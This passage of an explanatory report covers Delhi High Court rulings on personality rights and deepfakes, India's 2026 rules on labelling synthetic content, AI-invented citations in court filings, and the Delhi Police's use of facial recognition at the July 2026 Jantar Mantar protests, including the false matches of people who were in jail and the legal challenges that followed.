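Other judges began making these injunctions harder to get before Nandan's case. In the actor Ajay Devgn's case in November 2025, Justice Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora warned that plaintiffs who had not first complained to the platforms might lose the chance of an *ex parte* injunction, according to Verdictum's *Delhi High Court Protects Ajay Devgn’s Personality Rights Against AI Deepfakes*. When the former cricketer Sunil Gavaskar sued the next month, she told the platforms to treat his suit as a complaint, according to NDTV's *Delhi High Court Responds After Sunil Gavaskar Seeks Protection Of Personality Rights* (2025). Gedela did not discuss the requirement to complain to platforms first in Nandan's case.

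In August 2026 Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani narrowed the scope of personality rights in *Alakh Pandey v. John Doe(s) and Ors* (2026). Pandey, an online physics teacher, had asked for control over every aspect of his persona in every medium. Bhambhani wrote that the concept as Pandey claimed it "may be over broad" and protected him only against sexually vulgar portrayals, unlicensed monetisation and impersonation.

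Even these categories depend on how plaintiffs sort their evidence. Pandey's lawyers supplied the table of links, and several links they classed as vulgar or obscene are labelled as memes in their web addresses. The images may well be vulgar, but the people who posted them had no chance to argue otherwise before Bhambhani ordered the images removed.

The following week, the actor Janhvi Kapoor asked him to act against 6,884 links. He granted relief against the 552 (about 8%) that were grossly vulgar or pornographic on their face, and postponed a decision on the commercial ones. A day later Justice Singh gave Kapoor's sister Khushi a much wider order that covered her name, image and persona, and any AI-generated content exploiting them. Kumar (2026), in *[Part I] The Road Not Taken (Down)* compares these orders and describes personality rights as a "salad platter" of at least six separate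 claims.

Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav has similarly held that personality rights are not a single cause of action and that merely using someone's identity is not unlawful, as Thapliyal reports in *Personality Rights Not A Single Cause Of Action* (2026). He applied that view on 23 November in *Abhishek Sharma vs Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026), a cricketer's suit over AI-made images and unlicensed merchandise. Akila News (2026), a Gujarati-language outlet, reports that he found five kinds of complaint in the suit, involving different interests such as reputation, privacy and commercial value, and refused to treat them as one. In his view, fame affects the commercial value of an identity and the size of any loss, but does not determine who may sue.

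Kaurav, Bhambhani and Singh each sit alone, and none can overrule the others. Bhambhani arranged to hear three celebrity suits together from 30 September to decide how far personality rights extend (Srivastava, *Delhi High Court to decide personality rights cases of 3 celebrities together*). A ruling from a Division Bench or the Supreme Court would settle that question more firmly.

### Parody, criticism and people without lawyers

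Parody is safest under *DM Entertainment*, because the judge said that caricature is not in itself commercial exploitation. Bhambhani repeated the point, but many satirists earn advertising revenue from their videos, so a politician could argue that an AI-made sketch falls within Bhambhani's category of unlicensed monetisation. The court could sensibly distinguish videos that sell a politician's endorsement from those that comment on the politician, but it has yet to settle on a test.

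One image in Sharma's suit falsely presented his manager as his girlfriend. At a hearing in July, Justice Singh said there was "a thin line between defamation and personality rights", as ANI reported in *Delhi HC on Abhishek Sharma's Personality Rights Suit* (2026). Meta's lawyer objected that if personality rights covered all adverse content, platforms would have to "clean up the internet".

Whether a plaintiff claims defamation or a breach of personality rights matters because defamation law gives publishers more protection before trial. In *Bloomberg v. Zee* (2024), the Supreme Court said that judges should restrain publication at an early stage only in exceptional cases, such as where the material is malicious or palpably false. A plaintiff who presents the same complaint as a breach of personality rights may avoid that test. Many deepfakes are palpably false, so judges could restrain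 them even under the test. The risk is greater for true reports and opinions that appear in the same list of links.

If Kaurav is right about fame, ordinary people can sue, but few can pay a senior advocate. Without a suit, they depend on the complaint procedures that failed the finance author Ankur Warikoo, who has more than 15 million followers. In *Ankur Warikoo & Anr. v. John Doe & Ors* (2025), he described deepfakes in which he appeared to recommend shares and invited viewers into WhatsApp groups run by fraudsters. By his account, Meta sometimes removed one copy of a video and left up an identical one. The police closed his complaint without giving reasons, and the government's appeal committee sent him back to Meta. One fake stayed up for more than five months and gained almost 66,000 views. The court ordered the listed posts removed within 36 hours.

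### Free speech and the right to be heard

Gautam Bhatia, a constitutional lawyer whom Bhambhani appointed to advise the court, opposes such broad injunctions. He argued that Indian law provides no standalone personality rights claim that allows a sweeping order against unknown people, and that satire, memes and fan work deserve protection, as Thapliyal reports in *Broad 'Personality Rights' Claims Risk Free Speech* (2026).

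Defenders can answer that the orders are interim. Under the Code of Civil Procedure, anyone affected may ask the court to vary or cancel an *ex parte* injunction, and the court must try to decide the plaintiff's request within 30 days. Speed also matters, because a fraudulent video can cost viewers their savings before a judge can hear both sides.

That answer works well for fraud and pornography, where the person behind the video is unlikely to have a defence. It works less well for a fan with a few hundred subscribers, who has no reason to hire a lawyer over one deleted clip. Interim orders can also last for years. Amitabh Bachchan, another Bollywood actor, obtained his first order in November 2022, and the court gave final judgment only in November 2026, according to Thapliyal's *Delhi High Court Decrees Amitabh Bachchan's Personality Rights Suit Against Multiple Defendants* (2026). In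 Sharma's case, Kaurav made the interim order permanent but stated that he had not finally decided the underlying questions. He added that the order did not impose a blanket ban on news, criticism, satire, parody or fan expression.

Judges can also delay restraining defendants when the delay does little harm. In July, Singh had declined to restrain defendants newly added to Sharma's suit until they received the court's summons, Srivastava reports in *Delhi High Court issues summons in Abhishek Sharma's personality rights suit*.

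### The deepfake petitions

Two public interest litigations asked the court for general rules instead of protection for one person. Chaitanya Rohilla, a lawyer, petitioned in December 2023 for AI guidelines and a government block on websites that give access to deepfakes. Rajat Sharma, a television journalist and the chairman of India TV, petitioned in 2024 to block public access to software for making deepfakes. Sharma also sued on his own behalf and won a permanent injunction against people who circulated deepfakes of him, according to Thyagarajan in *Delhi High Court bars misuse of AI deepfakes*.

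In November 2024 MeitY told the court that it had set up a committee on deepfakes. A bench that included Gedela told the committee to study foreign regulation, hear from platforms and victims, and report within three months. In its March 2025 status report, MeitY reported support for labelling and better complaint systems among those it had consulted, and asked for more time. The court adjourned the petitions to July 2025. They had not led to any binding rules by then.

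### MeitY's rules on synthetic content

MeitY made binding rules in February 2026 by amending the Information Technology Rules, 2021. The amendment, which took effect on 20 February, covers audio, images and video created or altered by computer that could pass for a real person or event. It exempts routine editing, such as colour correction, and good-faith work on documents and teaching materials.

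Services that let people create synthetic content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent data that identifies its origin. They must also take technical measures against unlawful output, including child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and deceptive depictions of real people. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic content. MeitY dropped an earlier draft's requirement that labels fill at least a tenth of an image.

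The amendment also shortened the time that platforms have to respond.

| What the platform receives | Previous limit | Limit from 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or written government notice to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A person's complaint about intimate images or impersonation, including morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| A complaint seeking removal of certain other unlawful content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
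| Other user complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The two-hour limit should help people who cannot afford to sue, since a complaint costs nothing. But a platform that misses the limit risks losing its legal immunity for what users post, which matters mainly if somebody then takes it to court. There is no automatic fine. The short limits also give platforms a reason to delete material before checking it, a danger Bhatia sees in the court's own orders. Judges have kept to the older timetable. Singh gave platforms 36 hours in both Sinha's case and Khushi Kapoor's, after the three-hour limit had taken effect.

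The rules partly meet the petitions' demands. Rajat Sharma wanted the government to block deepfake tools, but the rules regulate their makers instead. Rohilla sought general AI guidelines, which the rules do not provide, and MeitY's non-binding guidelines of November 2025 do not fill that gap. Labels can also do little about people who run open models on their own computers and have no reason to mark a fake.

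### AI in the court's own work

MeitY's labelling rules do not cover text, the form of AI output that judges see most often. The Delhi High Court considered AI-generated text in August 2023, in *Christian Louboutin SAS v. The Shoe Boutique*. The French shoemaker had accused a Delhi firm of copying its designs and submitted a ChatGPT answer as evidence that Louboutin was known for spiked men's shoes. Justice Prathiba M. Singh, who decided Anil Kapoor's case a month later, asked ChatGPT a differently worded question and received a list of other brands that sold such shoes.

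Singh held that a chatbot's answer cannot be the basis for deciding legal or factual issues in court because it depends on the wording of the question and the training data, and may include invented cases. Judges and lawyers could use such tools for preliminary research at most. Louboutin still won protection for its designs because Singh compared the shoes themselves and the defendant agreed to stop copying them.

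The ruling concerns whether a chatbot's answer is true. It does not prevent a party from using an answer to prove what a chatbot produces, as ANI did against OpenAI and Sinha did against the chatbot platforms.

Singh's warning about invented cases proved accurate. In September 2025 a homebuyers' association filed a petition before Justice Girish Kathpalia that cited judgments that did not exist and quoted passages missing from real ones. It attributed paragraphs 73 and 74 to a Supreme Court judgment that has only 27 paragraphs. Opposing lawyers found the errors and blamed ChatGPT. The association withdrew the petition.

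Kerala's High Court adopted a written policy in July 2025 that bars judges in its district courts from using AI to reach findings or write judgments. The policy does not apply in Delhi. Neither the Louboutin ruling nor the homebuyers' case requires lawyers in Delhi to disclose that they used AI, so the court still depends on opposing counsel, or a judge with time to check each citation, to catch invented cases.

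## Facial recognition by the Delhi Police

The Delhi Police, who answer to the Union government, use facial recognition software to search crowds for people in their records. At a student protest in July 2026, they reported matches for 2,873 people, at least 25 of whom were in jail at the time. The meaning of these figures depends on what the police count as a match.

### Matches, identifications and evidence

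Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a set of measurements, compares them with those of stored photographs, and gives each comparison a similarity score. The system reports a match if a score reaches the similarity threshold, which the operator chooses. A match means only that the two pictures have similar measurements. It can identify the wrong person, because different people can look alike and stored photographs can be mislabelled.

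To identify someone, an officer has to confirm through fingerprints, documents or other means that the person on camera is the person in the record. Even a correct identification shows only that the person was there. People with criminal records may attend protests like anyone else, so a prosecutor would still need evidence of what they did.

In July 2022 the police said in reply to a request under the Right to Information (RTI) Act, which gives people access to government records, that they treated a score of 80% or more as a positive match. A.A. Rahim, an opposition member of Parliament, cites that reply in *Writ Petition under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to stop facial recognition at peaceful protests. Press reports gave a lower threshold of 60% for smart glasses that officers used at the Republic Day parade in January 2026.

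Both numbers are match thresholds, not accuracy rates, although Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, a summary for civil service exam candidates, calls the 80% figure an accuracy rate. A threshold of 80% does not mean that 80% of matches are correct. To measure accuracy, someone would have to test the system in street conditions on people whose identities they already knew, and count the mistakes. On any one system, a higher threshold gives fewer false matches but misses more of the people the police want. Scores from different products may not be comparable, so 60% on the glasses could be stricter or looser than 80% on the cameras.

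### From missing children to riot cases

The police obtained the software to look for missing children, following a Delhi High Court direction in *Sadhan Haldar*. The police reported a success rate of about 2% in 2018, and the Ministry of Women and Child Development put it below 1% the next year. These results gave little reason to expand the software's use, but they do not prove a high rate of false matches, since no software can find a child whose photograph is missing from the records it searches.

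The police did so anyway. In 2019 there were reports that they were using facial recognition on people protesting against a new citizenship law, which gave non-Muslim migrants from three neighbouring countries a faster route to nationality. An Indian Express investigation that year, summarised in The News Minute's *Explained*, found that the police searched three sets of records. One covered more than 150,000 "history-sheeters", people on file as repeat offenders, and another covered 2,000 terrorism suspects. The police had compiled the third, of "rabble-rousers and miscreants", from protest footage. They could therefore add someone to a database from footage of one protest and match their face at the next.

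In 2020 the police acknowledged in an RTI reply that they had acquired the software under the missing-children direction but were using it for investigations. The Hindu's *Delhi Police’s use of facial recognition technology* calls this "function creep", the gradual expansion of a tool's use beyond its original purpose. It lists uses after the 2020 riots in northeast Delhi, violence at the Red Fort in 2021 and riots in Jahangirpuri in 2022.

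Delhi Police officers investigating anti-Muslim slogans at a 2021 rally told The Hindu that facial recognition software could, at best, marginally narrow down suspects.

Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025), an investigation with the Indian news site The Wire, found that the police had arrested some people in the 2020 riot cases solely on the basis of facial recognition, without solid corroborating evidence. One man was refused bail four times and spent about two years in jail before he got it. He told The Wire that the person the police had identified as him in a video was at least five inches taller, with different hair and footwear and a different number of shirt pockets. In the case over the killing of Ratan Lal, a police head constable, 27 of the 29 accused were on bail when the investigation was published, and a court had discharged one.

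Being granted bail does not clear the accused man, and the description of the video is his own. But if that description is accurate, an officer could have found the mistake by comparing him with the video before arresting him.

### The Safe City network

In the riot cases, the police searched video after the event, whereas the Safe City project lets them search for faces live. When a camera detects someone with a criminal record, the system alerts the local police, according to Biometric Update's *Delhi to get 10000 additional CCTV cameras with facial recognition*.

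Amit Shah, the Union home minister, opened the latest phase in February 2026. A command centre at police headquarters, known as C4I, connects to smaller centres in districts and police stations. At the launch, the police said 2,100 AI-enabled cameras were working. They planned to add 10,000 cameras to a network that already included more than 15,000 older ones. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, puts the total at about 25,000, including cameras run by the metro and the railways. Some of these may not recognise faces. The software also reads number plates, detects hand gestures and measures crowd density.

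Reports vary widely on how many people the cameras can recognise. According to The News Minute, a senior officer spoke in 2025 of more than 20,000 known criminals, coverage of that year's Independence Day security gave a figure of about 300,000 records, and a trade publication later gave about 350,000. The number of records matters for accuracy as well as privacy, because each one adds another chance of a false match.

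Police credit the system with at least 200 arrests in the North West district since April 2024, according to The Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project*. In the North district, it helped police arrest at least 70 people accused of theft and snatching between September and November 2024. Catching thieves is a benefit, but arrest totals cannot show how many alerts pointed to the wrong person.

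The Internet Freedom Foundation says RTI replies show the police made no privacy assessment before introducing facial recognition. It also says nobody has made one for the Safe City project.

### The July 2026 protests at Jantar Mantar

Jantar Mantar, in central New Delhi, was the city's best-known protest site. On 20 June 2026 the protest movement Cockroach Janta Party (CJP) and several student groups began a sit-in and hunger strike there with police permission. They were protesting the leaks of national exam papers, including the paper for that year's medical entrance exam. According to Rahim, the crowd peaked at more than 10,000.

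On 20 July the CJP led a march towards Parliament to demand the education minister's resignation. Protesters tried to push through police barricades, according to JURIST's *India dispatch* (2026), and clashes followed. Amnesty International verified 17 videos from central Delhi that day and accused the authorities of using unnecessary or excessive force against peaceful protesters, including children. The police opened cases for rioting, assaults on public servants and damage to public property.

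By 24 July the police had put four facial recognition units at the site's main entrances and exits. Police sources quoted in The Pioneer's *Delhi Police deploy facial recognition system at Jantar Mantar* (2026) said the units were there to find wanted criminals, absconders and repeat offenders who might "infiltrate the protest", not to target ordinary protesters. Rahim alleges that officers also used smart glasses and a camera van that processed faces in real time, and that they did random fingerprint checks with a phone app.

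The police told the Supreme Court that the system had spotted 2,873 people with criminal records between 20 and 26 July. They attributed 2,402 of the matches to "Crime Kundli", their own biometric database, and 471 to criminal dossiers.

A small error rate can produce many false matches in a crowd of that size. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people each passed one camera a day for seven days. The system would run 70,000 face searches, and if 1% of them produced a false match, officers would receive 700 false alerts. The same person might trigger several alerts, so the number of people wrongly flagged could be lower than 700. A 1% rate is not especially high, because each search compares a face with the whole database. With 350,000 records, it amounts to about one false match in every 35 million comparisons.

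### The people who were in jail

A newspaper then checked police, jail and court records for 205 of the 2,873 people. At least 25 had been in Delhi's Tihar, Mandoli or Rohini prisons on the dates the system placed them at the protest.

| Alleged offence | People checked | In jail when matched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 101 | 17 | 17% |
| Attempted murder | 37 | 4 | 11% |
| Rape and sexual offences against children | 67 | 4 | 6% |
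| All | 205 | 25 | 12% |

At least 12% of the 205 people checked were wrongly matched. The true share could be higher because prison records reveal a false match only if the wrongly matched person happened to be in prison. If only half of the wrongly matched people were in prison, there would have been 50 errors among the 205.

The newspaper chose the 205 people by offence, not at random, so it would be unsound to estimate about 350 errors by applying the 12% figure to all 2,873 people. People accused of murder are more likely to be in custody than people accused of minor crimes, so a check of the full list might find a smaller share in jail even if the software made mistakes just as often.

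The system matched 21 of the 25 prisoners on 25 July. Rahim's petition cites a newspaper report from 24 July that said the police had already identified 2,500 people. If both dates are right, most of the matches were made before the day on which most of the known errors occurred. This may indicate a fault in the software or the record-keeping on 25 July, in addition to the ordinary risk of confusing similar faces.

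The police seem to accept the finding. They later established that 25 of the people were in jail and not at the site, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi Police files new FIR against 2,800 people with criminal antecedents* (2026).

### The police defence

In an affidavit in August, the police denied carrying out mass surveillance. They said the system did not profile or monitor everyone at the protest and picked out only people whose faces they had already linked to serious criminal cases, according to Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’*. They also said a match triggers no action by itself, because officers must first verify that the person was there.

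The first part of this defence applies only to the people who appear in the results. The software scans every face it captures, because it has to measure each one before comparing it with the stored photographs.

Verification is a better answer to the jail check, because officers who check each match properly should easily clear a prisoner once the jail confirms where he was. But the police gave the Supreme Court the figure of 2,873 while verification was still pending, and Civilsdaily points out that they have not set a standard or a deadline for it. Someone who spent that afternoon alone at home would also find that much harder to prove weeks later.

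The claim about serious cases is also doubtful. The police classed 1,884 of the 2,873 people under other offences. That leaves 989, the same number that an official told Madhyamam were suspected of heinous offences. Some of the 1,884 may also face serious charges, but the affidavit does not specify whether the people on the list were convicts, accused or merely named in a case.

### The Supreme Court's order of 1 September

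On 25 July the Union government had promised CJP leaders that it would withdraw the cases against protesters. These cases began with first information reports (FIRs), the documents that open a police investigation. To close an FIR, the police have to file a closure report, which a magistrate may reject. The government therefore asked the Supreme Court to use Article 142 of the constitution, which lets the court make any order needed to do complete justice.

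On 1 September the Court quashed the FIRs and barred new ones anywhere in India over the protests of 20 to 25 July. The only exception was a single fresh FIR that the Delhi Police could pursue against the 2,873 people, as Jain reports in *Supreme Court Quashes FIRs Across Country Over Student Protests; Bars Future FIRs* (2026).

Tushar Mehta, the Union government's solicitor general, told the Court that the new case would cover only bodily harm and destruction of property, not attendance. He also said it concerned people with records of "grave and heinous offenses only", according to LiveLaw's *Student protests live updates from Supreme Court hearing* (2026). Vrinda Grover, a lawyer for the protesters, objected that the police had shown prima facie only that the 2,873 people were present, not that they were involved in an offence. Supreme Court Observer's *SC quashes Jantar Mantar protest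 FIRs across India* quotes Chief Justice Surya Kant's response to the same concern: "We don't say they are offenders." The Court told the government to file the list of names and said its order would not be a binding precedent.

In practice, protesters identified by a facial recognition match lost the protection that everyone else at the protest received. They could face investigation because of an old record and a similarity score, even if they had done nothing unlawful at the protest. The Court also made its order before the jail check became public. Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) reported the finding on 4 September, three days after the order.

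Hindustan Times reported that the police registered the new FIR in October against about 2,800 people. The official had linked only 989 people to heinous offences, so either the 1,884 others include many grave cases or the FIR is broader than Mehta told the Court it would be.

### Two petitions against the surveillance

The September order did not decide whether the police may use facial recognition at protests. Rahim has petitioned the Supreme Court to decide that question. Aishe Ghosh, a former president of the students' union at Jawaharlal Nehru University, has filed a separate petition in the Delhi High Court challenging police filming.

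Ghosh complains that officers continuously filmed protesters, including while they ate, rested and sought medical help, and threatened to send the pictures to students' parents and colleges. Mehta called the petition "luxury litigation". He told the Division Bench that the police routinely record protests at Jantar Mantar and that protesters also post videos of them. His comparison is fair for filming, but not for searching a criminal database, which protesters' phones do not do. The bench asked whether any standard procedure governed policing at protest sites.

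Rahim filed his PIL on 28 July. On 13 August the Supreme Court agreed to hear it with related petitions, according to The Pioneer's *SC agrees to hear plea on facial recognition at Jantar Mantar* (2026). He wants the Court to stop the police from using facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until Parliament authorises it. He also wants people to be able to find out whether the police matched them, see their match score and have their data deleted. His counsel, Menaka Guruswamy, objected that private companies were holding protesters' data.

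### Applying the Puttaswamy test

Rahim relies mainly on *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), in which the Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right. The state may restrict it only if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate, which includes using the least restrictive means available.

The legal basis for the system is the weakest part of the police's case. The Union Ministry of Home Affairs told Parliament in 2025 that the system operates under a Delhi Police order of 9 June 2022, which authorises facial recognition to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals". The police issued this order themselves, but Rahim argues that *Puttaswamy* requires a law. He argues that the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022 does not meet this requirement because it covers people such as convicts, arrestees and detainees, not everyone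 in a crowd. The order also does not mention the thousands of other people whose faces the software must measure to find the suspects and criminals.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 does not itself authorise the police to scan crowds with facial recognition. According to The News Minute, the Act exempts government agencies from asking for consent when they need people's data for a function authorised by law, or to protect India's sovereignty, integrity or security. Neither exemption gives an agency new powers, and an agency that relies on the first must still name the law that authorises the function.

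The police should have less trouble showing a legitimate aim. Preventing violence and finding fugitives are proper police work, and people had clashed with officers on 20 July. A legitimate aim is harder to show for people who have a record but are not wanted for anything.

On proportionality, Rahim says barricades, entry checks, ordinary video and the officers already on site would have been enough. The police could reply that none of these would reliably find a fugitive in a crowd of 10,000. That argument would justify searching for a short list of wanted people, but not for everyone in the databases. Sweden, by contrast, allows live facial recognition only for serious crimes, terrorism and missing persons, and requires a prosecutor's approval first, according to The News Minute.

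The police also have to justify the data they keep. Rahim cites an Indian Express report in which a senior officer said the police were following no data-retention guidelines during the protests and might keep footage indefinitely. Deleting faces that matched nobody would intrude less on people's privacy and would not stop officers from catching a fugitive.

In *Malak Singh v. State of Punjab and Haryana* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed surveillance of habitual offenders within narrow limits but forbade surveillance that suppresses fundamental freedoms. The ruling gives the police some support for surveillance of the repeat offenders on their list, but not of the rest of the crowd.

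If the Court accepts only Rahim's argument about the legal basis, Parliament could pass a law authorising much the same system. His fallback request is for a data protection impact assessment before every deployment, which would require the police to consider false matches and data retention.

Jantar Mantar was no longer an official protest site by October, when the police opened a case against CJP leaders for entering it, according to The New Indian Express' *Delhi Police files FIR against CJP leaders* (2026). Rahim's petition still matters because it concerns peaceful assemblies anywhere in Delhi and the data the police collected in June and July.
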